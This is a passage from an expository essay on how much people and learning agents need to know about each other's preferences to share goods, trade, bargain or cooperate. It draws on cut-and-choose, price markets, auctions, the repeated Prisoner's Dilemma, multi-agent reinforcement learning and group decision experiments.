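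Automated opponents make dishonesty look safer than it might be among people. A human chooser might take the worse piece to punish a greedy cutter, and in the three-person procedures human opponents can move their own marks. The second experiment therefore matters, but its results are less clear, since only the rise under last diminisher, from 70 to 78, was too large to be easily explained by chance.

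The second experiment gives some idea of how knowledge affects the total, because the averages include both cutters and choosers. In cut-and-choose, the average rose from 92 to 97 points, so the average pair's total rose from about 184 to 194. That fits their tastes, since the cutter mostly wanted the left of the cake and the chooser the right. With the tastes in the icing example, the total would probably have fallen.

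### Prices

Cut-and-choose suits a few people sharing one cake. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) considered a whole economy, where no planner could collect all the knowledge of needs and circumstances scattered among millions of people. He argued that prices make collecting it unnecessary. In his example, tin becomes scarcer because a source of supply has disappeared or someone has found a new use for the metal. The price rises, and people use less tin without needing to know which of these happened.

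A price can make up for missing facts, such as the loss of a mine, as well as for missing knowledge of preferences, such as how a new use has changed what some buyers want. The users of tin therefore need to share fewer facts than the two children, who both have to see the same cake.

Suppose four people each want a bicycle and value it at £90, £70, £50 and £30. Four others each own one and value it at £20, £40, £60 and £80. At a price of £55, the people who value a bicycle at £90 and £70 want to buy, and the owners who value theirs at £20 and £40 want to sell. Two bicycles change hands, for a total gain of £90 + £70 − £20 − £40 = £100, the most these eight people can achieve. Each person only has to compare £55 with their own value.

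If buyers and owners pair off without a common price, every deal can benefit both sides and the total gain can still be low. The £90 buyer might deal with the £80 owner, the £70 buyer with the £60 owner, the £50 buyer with the £40 owner and the £30 buyer with the £20 owner. Each sale would produce a gain of £10, so the total would be only £40.

Traders still have to find the right price, though none of them knows enough to calculate it. In a double auction, a common trading rule, buyers call out bids and sellers call out offers until someone accepts. A buyer who will pay at most £50 for a bicycle drops out when others bid more, without learning who they are or why they want one.

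The economist Vernon Smith, in *Markets as Economizers of Information* (2010, first published in 1982), used laboratory markets to test Hayek's argument. In experiments of this kind, researchers give each trader a private value or cost and pay them according to what they gain from trading. They can then compare the traders' total gain with the maximum possible. *Testing the Hayek hypothesis*, by Al-Ubaydli, Boettke and Albrecht, reports that Smith surveyed the results and found strong support for the claim that traders can realise the gains from trade even when each has only a small part of the relevant information, nobody directs the market and traders set their own prices.

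Al-Ubaydli and colleagues then looked at newer experiments with more varied participants, such as professional traders. These mostly supported Hayek too, but in some settings experienced traders or wider knowledge of prices reduced the gains.

Al-Ubaydli and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why even small markets can do well. According to a theorem by Dubey, Simon and Benassy, if at least two buyers and two sellers are active, any equilibrium with trade gives the same outcome as perfect competition. The market with the £55 price meets this condition. But the theorem assumes that traders act as if they knew everything about the market. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues argue that real traders can come to act this way by trading repeatedly and watching prices. Traders who meet only once can't do this, which is why the small markets that Rustichini and colleagues studied lose some of the gains.

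Hayek might have objected to these experiments, because the researchers decide in advance what each trader wants. He thought people partly discover how much they value things by competing for them. If so, a buyer's preferences may not be fully formed before trading starts, and there would be less for anyone else to know. Smith answered that much of Hayek's argument still applies when the values are fixed.

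### Traders who bid at random

In 1993 the economists Gode and Sunder tested how much a market's success depends on its traders' intelligence by simulating a double auction in which computer traders bid at random. Buyers could bid anything from zero up to what the good was worth to them, and sellers could ask anything from their own cost up to a fixed ceiling, so no trader could make a loss. The traders did not learn and had no information about each other's preferences, yet they achieved close to 100% of the possible gains from trade.

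The bicycle market helps to explain why. If its traders bid at random under these limits, the £90 buyer would sometimes bid £80, but the £30 buyer could never bid more than £30. The highest bids would therefore usually come from buyers who value a bicycle highly, and the lowest offers from sellers who value one little, so the people who should trade with each other usually would.

The limit on bids accounts for much of the efficiency, because it brings each trader's own preferences into the market. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicates Gode and Sunder's results and shows that they also depend crucially on an overlooked assumption about the trading rules. In Gode and Sunder's market, each sale cancelled all unaccepted bids and offers, so traders had to submit new ones. Researchers also disagree about whether prices in these simulations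 settle near the competitive level. The simulations still show that traders can divide goods well without understanding one another, but only when the rules suit the task.

### An auction with two bids

In some procedures, people state their preferences directly. Suppose a charity shop is selling a piano that is worth £80 to Ann and £60 to Ben. Each gives the shop a sealed bid. The higher bidder gets the piano but pays the lower bid, so if both bid honestly, Ann gets it for £60. This is a second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961.

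Ann's bid affects whether she wins, but not how much she pays if she does. If she bid £70, she would still win and pay £60. If she bid £50, she would lose the piano, though she could have had it for £20 less than it is worth to her. Bidding £100 would change the result only if Ben bid between £80 and £100, and she would then pay more than the piano is worth to her. So she can't do better than bid £80, whatever Ben does. She doesn't even need to know how much people like Ben usually pay for pianos. The haggling buyer who offered £41.67 for a bicycle needed that kind of knowledge, because her offer affected the price.

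The shop learns what both bidders would pay, but the bidders learn much less about each other. Ben finds out only that Ann bid more than he did. Ann finds out Ben's bid because it is the price she pays, but only after she has submitted her own. If there had been a third bidder, she would know the second-highest bid but not who made it.

Both bidders have to trust the shop. If it saw the bids and slipped in a false one of £79, Ann would pay £19 more. The auction also works smoothly because the shop will sell at any price. A seller who secretly valued the piano at £70 would have a reason to overstate that value, which would bring back the conflict that Myerson and Satterthwaite studied.

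### How much the procedure has to learn

Nisan and Segal, in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (2006), proved that even if a procedure spares people from learning each other's preferences, any exchange of messages that finds the most valuable way to allocate goods must also reveal a set of supporting prices. These are prices at which each person, choosing freely, would pick exactly what the allocation gives them. In the bicycle market, £55 is a supporting price. Earlier research had left open whether a different kind of procedure could reach an efficient outcome without revealing such prices.

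A procedure can establish that an allocation is the best one only by ruling out all the others. To rule out giving a bicycle to a buyer who values it at £50, it only has to establish that his value is below £55. An efficient procedure can therefore work with much less than everyone's full preferences, as long as it collects enough information to set the prices. Segal describes this result as a formal version of Hayek's insight about prices.

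Setting a separate price for each item sometimes can't produce the best allocation. Suppose a market has two empty stalls. Ann's business needs both, which are worth £100 to her together and nothing separately. Ben needs only one, and either is worth £60 to him. The best allocation gives Ann both stalls. Each stall would have to cost at least £60 to deter Ben, but Ann would then have to pay at least £120 for the two, and she would refuse. The market manager can instead charge £60 for one stall and £80 for both. Ann will then take both, and Ben has nothing to gain from taking either.

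The manager needed three prices for two stalls: one for each stall and one for the pair. *L* different items can form 2^*L* − 1 bundles. Nisan and Segal show that dividing the items efficiently between two parties requires a price for each bundle, which means 7 prices for three items, 1,023 for ten and more than a billion for thirty. They also prove that no way of encoding the prices avoids this growth, so the communication needed rises exponentially with the number of items. This would be true even if both parties answered every question truthfully.

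The burden is so heavy because the procedure has to work for any preferences the parties might have. For thirty items, each party would need to report only thirty numbers if the value of a bundle were always the sum of the values of its items, or if the items were identical, so that only the quantity mattered. But Nisan and Segal (2002) found in an earlier draft, *The Communication Complexity of Efficient Allocation Problems*, that efficiency still requires exponential communication when extra items become less valuable the more a party already has, as they often do.

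Two parties can achieve at least half of the best possible total value with very little communication. Each states one number, their value for the whole collection, and whoever values it more takes everything. The best possible total can't be more than twice the higher number, because neither party's share in any division is worth more to them than the whole collection. But Nisan and Segal show that guaranteeing more than half, whatever the parties' preferences, again requires exponential communication.

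Cut-and-choose also uses very little information, just one cut and one choice between two pieces. That is enough to give each child a fair share, but it reveals too little about their tastes to ensure that each part of the cake goes to the child who likes it more. An efficient procedure requires more information about the parties' preferences, even if they never learn each other's. Ann and Ben don't have to discuss their businesses with each other, but the market manager has to find out that Ann will pay £80 for the pair of stalls and that Ben won't.

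## Can repeated interaction replace knowledge of preferences?

Two people can learn to help each other without knowing what the other wants, or even that the other exists. In the 1950s the psychologist Joseph Sidowski and his colleagues put paired students in separate rooms, each with two buttons, a points counter and electrodes on one hand, and told them to score as many points as they could. Each student believed they were working alone. One button gave a point to the student in the other room and the second gave that student a shock, so a student's presses had no direct effect on their own score.

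Psychologists call this the minimal social situation. *Learning to cooperate without awareness in multiplayer minimal social situations* (Colman, Pulford and colleagues, 2010) gives an everyday version. Every morning Alf packs his son either raisins or cheese sticks, and Beth packs her daughter either popcorn or peanuts. The children share their snacks at school, but their parents don't know this. Alf's son is allergic to peanuts and Beth's daughter to cheese, so each parent's choice decides whether the other parent's child falls ill.

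### Keep what worked, change what didn't

The psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley suggested in 1959 that people in this situation follow a simple rule: repeat a choice if a reward followed it, and switch if a punishment did. If both people follow this rule and choose at the same time, they reach mutual reward by the third round at the latest:

| Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 onwards |
|---|---|---|
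| Both reward | Both reward | Both reward |
| Both punish | Both reward | Both reward |
| One rewards, the other punishes | Both punish | Both reward |

Suppose Alf packs raisins and Beth packs peanuts, as in the last row. Alf's son falls ill, so Alf switches to cheese. Beth's daughter is fine, so Beth packs peanuts again. On the second day both children fall ill and both parents switch. From the third day on, Alf packs raisins, Beth packs popcorn and both children stay well.

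Real people are much slower. According to Colman and colleagues, in early experiments typically about 75% of choices rewarded the other player after 200 rounds, and only a few pairs settled on rewarding each other every time. In their own experiment with ten pairs, each player earned either 5 pence or nothing in each round. Mutual reward slowly became more common, though nobody guessed that another person was involved. In the last 50 rounds, players who had just earned money followed the rule and repeated their choice more than 80% of the time, but those who had earned nothing followed it and switched only about half the time.

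People may not use this rule at all. Siegel (1976), in *Development of Cooperation Between Children in the Minimal Social Situation*, tested 19 pairs of young schoolchildren, and ten pairs learned to reward each other without help. But the children followed the rule only about half the time at first, and not significantly more often later. Mitropoulos (2000), in *Learning under minimal information*, paid adults for their results and found that their choices fitted neither a version of this rule nor another standard model of learning. The adults seemed to be trying out patterns, which made a simple problem harder. Two people who follow the rule can therefore reach mutual reward without knowing anything about each other, but the rule describes people's actual behaviour only roughly.

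Groups larger than two do worse. If three people sit in a ring and each one's choice rewards or punishes the next, the rule leads to mutual reward only if all three happen to start with the same kind of choice, which has a 1 in 4 chance. In a ring of four, the rule should always lead to mutual reward, but Colman and colleagues saw no learning in groups of three, four or six. A single mistake by anyone in the ring can undo the whole group's progress.

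### Why taking turns breaks the pattern

The rule also fails if two people take turns. Suppose Alf packs raisins, and Beth then packs peanuts, which make Alf's son ill. Alf switches to cheese, which makes Beth's daughter ill, so Beth switches to popcorn. Alf's son is fine, so Alf sticks with cheese. Beth's daughter is ill again, so Beth goes back to peanuts. Alf's son falls ill, so Alf goes back to raisins. Beth's daughter is now well, so Beth sticks with peanuts. They are back where they started, and each child is well only one time in three.

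In 1962, Kelley and his colleagues compared pairs who chose simultaneously with pairs who took turns. As Siegel describes the experiment, pairs who knew nothing about each other did better when they chose simultaneously. Other pairs knew that each person controlled the other's points, but not which button did what. Among these informed pairs, those who took turns solved the problem as often as those who chose simultaneously, although they needed more rounds. Knowing a shared fact about how the game worked made up for the failure of the blind rule, and nobody had to learn anything new about the other's preferences.

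Other evidence on whether knowing about the other players helps is mixed. Siegel cites a 1970 study in which eight of nine informed pairs reached mutual reward, compared with three of seven uninformed pairs. Sidowski had found no difference in 1957. Colman and colleagues found that informed pairs did slightly worse than uninformed ones, and they suggest that this knowledge gave people more wrong theories to test.

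All these pairs had a big advantage because each person could reward the other without giving anything up. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cooperates gives up the higher payoff from defecting.

### Tit for tat

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs that would play the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other for many rounds. In each round, both programs got 3 points if they both cooperated and 1 if they both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got 0. Anatol Rapoport won with tit for tat, a program that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Tit for tat also won a second, larger tournament, although the entrants had seen the results of the first.

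Tit for tat can never outscore its partner in a single match. Over 200 rounds, a program that always defects gets 204 points against tit for tat, which gets 199. But two tit-for-tat players get 600 each, and Rapoport's tit-for-tat program won the tournament because it reached mutual cooperation with so many other programs.

A player using tit for tat only has to see the other's last move and never needs to estimate what the other wants. But the other's preferences still affect whether it works. With Axelrod's payoffs, no strategy does better against tit for tat than always cooperating, provided there is always at least a two-thirds chance of another round. Suppose, though, that one player secretly values defecting while the other cooperates at 10 instead of 5. By alternating between defection and cooperation, that player gets 10 and 0 in turn, an average of 5 a round instead of the 3 from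 steady cooperation, so tit for tat would not stop the defections however long the game lasted.

Both players must also be able to tell a cooperative move from a hostile one. The students in Sidowski's experiment couldn't have used tit for tat, because they didn't see each other's choices or know which button helped the other player. Outside the laboratory, telling the two kinds of move apart may take some knowledge of preferences. For example, if a man trims his neighbour's hedge as a favour, she may take it as an insult because she liked it tall.

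Such misunderstandings lower the payoffs of players using tit for tat. If Ann defects by mistake in round 10, Ben copies her in round 11, she copies that in round 12, and they take turns defecting until another mistake stops them. Two players recover faster if each repeats a move that worked and switches after one that failed. Suppose they count 5 and 3 as successes and 1 and 0 as failures. Ann's mistake gets her 5, so she defects again in round 11, while Ben gets 0 and switches to defecting. Both then get 1, so both return to cooperation in round 12. Each player can follow this rule using only their own payoffs, without seeing the other's moves.

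But that rule cooperates every other round with someone who always defects, and gets nothing in return. In theory, it also outperforms other strategies only if the players move at the same time (Wedekind and Milinski, 1996, *Human cooperation in the simultaneous and the alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*).

### Learning without the other's payoffs

Both rules are examples of what Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call uncoupled learning. A learning rule is uncoupled if a player adjusts its behaviour using its own payoffs and what the others do, but not the others' payoffs. They point out that it is much easier to observe what other people do than why they do it.

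One such rule is regret matching, which Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, introduced in 2000. Suppose two delivery drivers meet at a one-lane bridge every morning, and each must decide whether to go or wait. For one of them, Dora, going while the other waits is worth 5, waiting while he goes is worth 3, both waiting is worth 1 and both going is worth 0. After 20 mornings she decides what to do next as follows:

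1. She went this morning, so she looks back at all the mornings when she went. There were ten. The other driver waited on two of them and went on eight, so she got 2 × 5 = 10 in total.
2. She works out what she would have got by waiting on those ten mornings instead, which is 2 × 1 + 8 × 3 = 26.
3. The difference, 16, is her regret. Spread over all 20 mornings, it comes to 0.8.
4. She divides this by a fixed number, say 12, and gets about 7%. That is her chance of waiting tomorrow. Otherwise she goes again. If waiting would have been no better, she would not switch at all.

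Dora never needs to know how much the other driver minds waiting. If both drivers follow the rule, the frequencies of their combined choices approach what game theorists call correlated equilibria. A traffic light at the bridge would produce one of these, because it signals one driver to go and the other to wait, and neither gains by disobeying if the other obeys. With regret matching, the history that both drivers have seen can link their choices in a similar way, without a traffic light. *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, a later paper by Hart and Mas-Colell, gives a similar result for players who, like Sidowski's students, know only their own options and the payoffs they have received so far.

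But a correlated equilibrium can be a bad outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players who use regret matching end up defecting. Defecting always gives a higher payoff than cooperating, so they regret only the rounds in which they cooperated. Once both have switched to defection, neither switches back. Regret matching can therefore leave two players worse off than tit for tat would.

### What uncoupled rules cannot guarantee

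The equilibria in earlier sections, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' without any shared signal, are called Nash equilibria. Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that if players adjust their strategies smoothly over time and don't experiment at random, no uncoupled rule is sure to lead to a Nash equilibrium, even in games that have only one.

One of their examples has three players, each choosing between two options. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. If every successful mismatch has a payoff of 1, the only equilibrium is for all three to choose at random with equal odds. If one of player 3's two possible mismatches has a payoff of 1.083 instead, player 1 must pick the first option 52% of the time to keep player 3 indifferent, while the other two players stay at 50%.

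Player 1 can't see player 3's payoffs. If player 1 is at 52% and the others are at 50%, it can't tell whether it has drifted from the equilibrium of the first game or is at the equilibrium of the second. It must stay where it is in the second game, so an uncoupled rule makes it stay there in the first game too, and player 1 doesn't correct its error. The same is true of the other two players, and Hart and Mas-Colell show that small errors then grow instead of dying out.

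Players who use an uncoupled rule know their own payoffs and each other's choices, as in Aumann and Brandenburger's first result. With this knowledge, rational players will stay in an equilibrium once they reach it, but they may never reach it.

Some uncoupled rules do reach equilibrium in particular kinds of game, such as two-player games in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. But a player who knows it is in such a game can work out the other's payoffs from its own, and so knows the other's preferences. Random experiments can also help. In *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2006) found that players who use them and remember the last two rounds can reach an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, if the game has one.

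Such a search can take very long in a large group. Hart and Mansour (2010), in *How long to equilibrium?*, study how much players must communicate to find a Nash equilibrium if each initially knows only its own payoffs. They count every observed move as communication and show that the amount needed grows exponentially with the number of players. An earlier version, *The Communication Complexity of Uncoupled Nash Equilibrium Procedures* (2007), shows that finding an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, or establishing that none exists, can take an amount of communication proportional to the number of possible combinations of choices. If each player has two options, that number doubles with every extra player.

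The proof uses a game in which half the players are satisfied with one list of combinations of actions and the other half with another. The only equilibria are the combinations on both lists, and finding one, or making sure there is none, can require comparing the lists almost entry by entry. Finding a correlated equilibrium takes far less communication, which grows only polynomially with the number of players. For two people with a few options each, finding either kind of equilibrium is manageable.

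### A rule that finds the highest total

Reaching an equilibrium is only worthwhile if the equilibrium is good. In 2014 Jason Marden, Peyton Young and Lucy Pao published a rule that leads players to the combination of choices with the highest total payoff, although each sees only its own payoffs. Each player is in one of two states, content or discontent, and remembers a benchmark, which consists of one action and the payoff that came with it. The payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and a small number ε controls how often players experiment. In each round:

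1. A content player repeats its benchmark action, but very occasionally tries another one.
2. A discontent player picks any of its actions at random.
3. If a content player repeats its benchmark action and gets its benchmark payoff, it stays content and changes nothing.
4. Otherwise, the player makes its latest action and payoff its new benchmark. It is then content with probability ε^(1 − *u*), where *u* is the payoff it has just received, and discontent if not.

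A discontent player is more likely to become content when its payoff is higher. For example, in one Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 0.6, mutual defection gives each 0.3, and a lone defector gets 0.8 while its partner gets 0.1. If ε is 0.01 and two discontent players both happen to cooperate, each becomes content with probability 0.01^0.4, or about 16%, so the chance that both do is about 2.5%. If they both happen to defect, the chance that both become content is about 0.16%.

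Multiplying the players' probabilities of settling adds the exponents, so the chance that everyone settles depends on the sum of their payoffs. Nobody has to report a payoff or calculate the total. Players leave a settled state only after a rare experiment, which is equally likely whatever the payoffs. Since they also settle more easily where the total is higher, the share of time they spend where it is highest approaches 100% as ε approaches 0.

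The rule requires that every part of the group can be affected by what the rest do, because a dissatisfied player has to be able to unsettle the others. It can also be extremely slow. In the example, a content player might experiment with probability ε³, or once in a million rounds. If both players first settled on defection, they would stay there for about 500,000 rounds on average. Raising ε shortens the wait, but players then spend more of their time on worse outcomes.

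Everyone also has to follow the rule, and a selfish player may prefer not to. Suppose one player refuses to be content with anything except its favourite outcome, in which it alone defects and gets 0.8, and keeps choosing at random until that happens. Its partner's payoff then keeps changing, so the partner can't settle on any other outcome. The partner eventually settles for 0.1, and the stubborn player gets 0.8 most of the time instead of 0.6. The rule therefore suits machines with one designer, such as a set of wind turbines, better than strangers with separate interests.

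### Selfish players who don't know the payoffs

Selfish players can sometimes sustain cooperation without knowing the payoffs. In 2010, Drew Fudenberg and Yuichi Yamamoto studied such players, who may also not know exactly how one another's actions affect the signals they observe. For example, two farmers might share a stream without knowing how much water it can supply or how much a dry week would harm their crops. Both can see the water level, which depends on how much each takes.

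Fudenberg and Yamamoto looked for strategies that no player would want to abandon even after learning the true payoffs. They found that patient players can do almost as well as if they had known the payoffs from the beginning. The farmers could spend the first few weeks testing the stream, then ration the water accordingly and punish anyone who took too much.

This works only if the signals are informative enough. The water level must help the farmers work out which situation they are in and who has broken the agreement. The farmers also start with a list of possible situations and the payoffs in each, so they know what each of them might want, but not which situation they are in.

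### Learning agents

Researchers have tried to get AI agents to cooperate through reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and does more of what earns it reward. Two agents that learn this way in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma often end up defecting, because each treats the other as a fixed part of its surroundings. An agent can do better by taking into account that its partner is learning too. If it rewards cooperation and punishes defection, as tit for tat does, a partner that learns from its own rewards will find that cooperating earns it more.

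In LOLA, a method that Jakob Foerster and his colleagues published in 2018, each agent calculates how its own behaviour will change its partner's next step of learning. In its basic form, the calculation uses the partner's payoffs and assumes that the partner learns in a particular way. Alexander Meulemans and his colleagues presented a method in 2025 that reduces the need for such knowledge. Their agents use long records of play, which contain traces of how the partner is learning, and they learned to cooperate in several standard dilemmas.

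Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) simplify this further in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. They train sequence models, which predict what comes next from what came before, against a wide variety of partners. Because an agent may face any of these partners, it has to work out from the first moves which kind it has met. The agents learn to do this and adapt within a single episode, without any built-in assumption about how the partner learns. Weis and colleagues conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning, with each agent trained separately, can produce cooperation if the partners are diverse enough.

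These agents infer how a partner behaves, but they don't need to work out what it wants. Their training also gives them something like the aggregate knowledge in Harsanyi's model, since they have met many kinds of partner and learned what to expect from each. They need only a few moves within an episode to recognise a familiar kind. A partner unlike any in their training could still mislead them, and they would have much less experience to help them recover.

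## When does knowing the other party's preferences do harm?

A cake-cutter who knows the chooser's tastes can use them to get more for herself, which leaves the chooser worse off. In other situations, knowing what the other party wants leaves both parties worse off.

Suppose Row and Column play the Prisoner's Dilemma ten times. In each round, each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.5 and the cooperator gets −0.5. It is common knowledge that each cares only about its own total and that round ten is the last.

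In round ten, both players defect, as they would in a single game, because there is no later round. In round nine, both can foresee this and can do nothing to change it, so they defect then too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to round eight and so on back to round one. Each player ends up with 0, when cooperating throughout would have given each of them 10.

Every step relies on knowing the other player's preferences. Column knows Row is selfish, so it is certain that Row will defect in round ten and sees no point in cooperating in round nine.

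### A useful doubt

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) note in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that people in experiments commonly cooperate for at least some of the rounds. They show that selfish, rational players could do the same if one of them had a small doubt about the other.

Suppose there are only two rounds, and Column thinks Row might be a tit-for-tat player. If Row is selfish instead, it defects in both rounds, because Column will defect in the last round anyway and Row would gain nothing by seeming friendly. Column's totals are then:

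| | Row plays tit for tat | Row is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **Column cooperates, then defects** | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 | −0.5 + 0 = −0.5 |
| **Column defects twice** | 1.5 + 0 = 1.5 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

By cooperating first, Column gains 1 if Row plays tit for tat and loses 0.5 if Row is selfish. If *q* is the probability that Row plays tit for tat, cooperating first is worthwhile when *q* is at least 0.5(1 − *q*), or one third.

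A much smaller doubt is enough in a long game, because even a selfish Row then has a reason to act like a tit-for-tat player. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds and Column thinks there is a 1% chance that Row plays tit for tat. The argument of Kreps and colleagues then runs as follows:

1. Column can cooperate until Row defects, and defect from then on. This earns 1,000 against a tit-for-tat player and loses at most 0.5 against a selfish one, so Column can expect at least 0.01 × 1,000 − 0.5 = 9.5.
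2. A tit-for-tat player never defects first, so a selfish Row that does so gives itself away. Both players are then known to be selfish, and backward induction applies to the remaining rounds. Row gets at most 1.5 from its defection and nothing afterwards.
3. If Row plays tit for tat instead, it never falls more than 2 points behind Column, so it shares in whatever Column earns. Even on cautious assumptions, Row can expect about 6.5 from cooperating in the first round and continuing in this way. A selfish Row therefore plays tit for tat too.
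4. Column now knows that Row will copy any early defection, whatever kind of player Row is, so Column also does best to cooperate.

Kreps and colleagues prove that players defect only near the end of the game in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on, though other equilibria may exist. With a 1% doubt and these payoffs, both players cooperate as long as more than 503 rounds remain. That limit doesn't depend on the length of the game, so in a game of 100,000 rounds they would cooperate more than 99% of the time. The limit is loose, so cooperation should usually last longer.

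Cooperation can survive even if Column knows that Row is selfish, as long as Row isn't sure that Column knows. Row will still play tit for tat in the hope of fooling Column, and Column will play along because it profits from the pretence. Cooperation can also survive if Row knows that Column knows, as long as Column isn't sure that Row knows this. The full backward induction requires the players' selfishness to be common knowledge, which is a much stronger condition than each knowing what the other wants.

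Doubt about the payoffs in a single round is less helpful. Suppose Row and Column each think the other might prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator. They can then cooperate until the last few rounds, but only if each expects the other to, and they may instead defect throughout. The doubt must also be mutual. If everyone knows that Row is selfish, Row will defect in the last round, and so will Column, even if it prefers mutual cooperation. The same reasoning then rules out cooperation in each earlier round.

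Certainty about a fact can prevent cooperation, just as certainty about preferences can. According to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible. Certainty is harmful here only because what the players are certain of discourages cooperation. If Column were certain that Row played tit for tat, it would cooperate in every round but the last.

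In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the 1982 model in the laboratory and concluded that it seemed to predict behaviour well. In such experiments, cooperation usually declines over the rounds but doesn't disappear. Some people cooperate even when they play only once, so a player who doubts that their partner is selfish is often right.

### Two ideas of a fair split

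Bargainers can also fail to agree because they know too much. In *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Malouf (1982) describe an experiment they first published in 1979, in which pairs of people bargained by computer over how to divide 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of winning a personal cash prize. If a pair didn't agree in time, neither person got anything.

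In one of the games, the first player's prize was $1.25 and the second player's was $3.75. In eight pairs, each player knew only their own prize, and these pairs split the tickets almost equally, 49 to 51 on average. In eleven pairs, both players knew both prizes, and the first player got 67 tickets on average and the second player 33. This was closer to the 75 to 25 split that would have given both players the same expected winnings. The agreements in these eleven pairs also varied much more.

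Standard bargaining theory predicted that telling players the size of each other's prizes would make no difference. Whatever the prizes were, each player wanted more tickets and knew the other did too, so in that sense they already knew each other's preferences over the possible splits. But learning how much money the other could win gave them a second idea of what was fair.

*Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) reviews a follow-up experiment from 1981 that stated the prizes in chips, which players could exchange for money. When players knew how many chips the other could win but not what the chips were worth, they went back to splitting the tickets about equally. Information changed the agreements only when it suggested a standard of fairness that people took seriously, and equal numbers of chips does not seem to have been one.

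*The Role of Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Murnighan, 1982) tested how agreements changed with what players knew about each other's prizes. Each pair divided 100 lottery tickets, which set each player's chance of winning their own prize. One player's prize was $20 and the other's was $5, so the $5 player needed 80 tickets for their expected winnings to be equal. Agreements stayed close to 50–50 when the $5 player didn't know both prizes. When the $5 player did know, agreements moved more than halfway towards 80–20, according to *Behavioural Economics* (Crawford, 2013).

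In half of the conditions, the experimenters announced to both players who would be told what. In the other half, they said only that the other player might or might not know both prizes. The lecture slides *Nash Bargaining* give the percentage of negotiations that failed:

| Who knew both prizes | Announced | Not announced |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither player** | 14% | 8% |
| **Only the $20 player** | 20% | 17% |
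| **Only the $5 player** | 19% | 33% |
| **Both players** | 17% | 26% |

When nobody announced who knew what, negotiations failed about three times as often if both players knew the prizes as if neither did. With an announcement, the failure rates differed by only three percentage points, which is too small to mean much. Knowledge of the prizes therefore did most harm when the players couldn't tell whether they shared it. Negotiations failed most often, 33% of the time, when only the $5 player knew the prizes. That player had a reason to ask for more than half, but the $20 player had only their word for it. The $5 player may also have suspected the $20 player of pretending not to know.

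Crawford explains the failures as a coordination problem. Nearly any split is better for both players than no deal, so each tries to guess the least that the other will accept. If an equal split of the tickets is the only obvious answer, they tend to settle on it. If equal winnings is an equally obvious answer, the $5 player may hold out for 80 tickets while the $20 player holds out for 50, and both get nothing.

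The players weren't necessarily all trying to be fair. When the experimenters announced that only the $20 player knew both prizes, $20 players usually refused to reveal their own prize. Many $5 players complained that they suspected unfair treatment, but most of them settled for half the tickets. Keeping the prizes secret can make agreement easier, but in these experiments it worked against the player with less to win.

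Knowing more doesn't always cause failure, either. In a 1975 experiment that Roth and Malouf review, ten pairs divided 60 poker chips, which were worth 1 cent each to one player and 2 cents each to the other. Both players knew these values. All ten pairs agreed to give 40 chips to the first player and 20 to the second, so that each received 40 cents. Meeting face to face over small stakes, the pairs apparently had no trouble agreeing on what was fair.

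Past experience can also decide between the two ideas. Roth and Schoumaker had people with prizes of $10 or $40 play 15 games against computer programs that they believed were other people. Some programs were set up to let the $10 player get 80% of the tickets, and others to lead to an equal split. The players then bargained with real people who had been through the same training, and each could see the other's recent results. Everyone knew both prizes, but the two groups reached different agreements, so what players had come to expect from each other mattered as well as what they knew about the prizes.

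### Opinions that crowd out facts

People who want the same thing have no reason to bluff or hold out, but they may still make a worse decision if they begin by telling each other their preferences.

Psychologists study this with a task called a hidden profile, which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985. A group has to find the best of several options, but the facts that reveal it are scattered among the members. The facts each member starts with point to a worse option. Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, use a version with three candidates for a professorship. Leaving out the neutral facts, the candidates look like this:

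| | All the facts | What one member starts with |
|---|---|---|
| **Candidate A** | 8 good, 3 bad | 4 good, 3 bad |
| **Candidate B** | 5 good, 3 bad | 5 good, 1 bad |
| **Candidate C** | 5 good, 3 bad | 3 good, 1 bad |

A member who sees only the right-hand column will probably favour B. If the others have similar selections of facts, they will favour B too, even though the group together knows enough to see that A is best. Groups usually fail at such tasks. They talk mostly about facts everyone already has, partly because any member can bring those up, while only one person can mention a fact nobody else knows.

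*Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions* (Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2010) tested whether learning other group members' preferences leads to worse decisions. In the first three experiments, people worked alone with written information. Some received made-up reports of which option the other group members preferred, and others received none. All of them then read the facts that the other members supposedly held, which gave them enough information to find the best option. Those who had read the reports were less likely to find it.

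Knowing the others' preferences seems to do harm because people who had seen them paid less attention to the facts that came afterwards. The first two experiments ruled out the explanations that people were defending their own first choice or had too much to read. In the third experiment, knowing the others' preferences did harm even when one of the other members supposedly favoured the right option.

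*Don't start group discussions by sharing initial preferences* (Jarrett, 2010) describes the fourth experiment, in which 180 students in 60 groups of three held real discussions to choose the best of three job candidates. Groups that began by sharing their preferences were far worse at pooling what they knew and choosing the right person.

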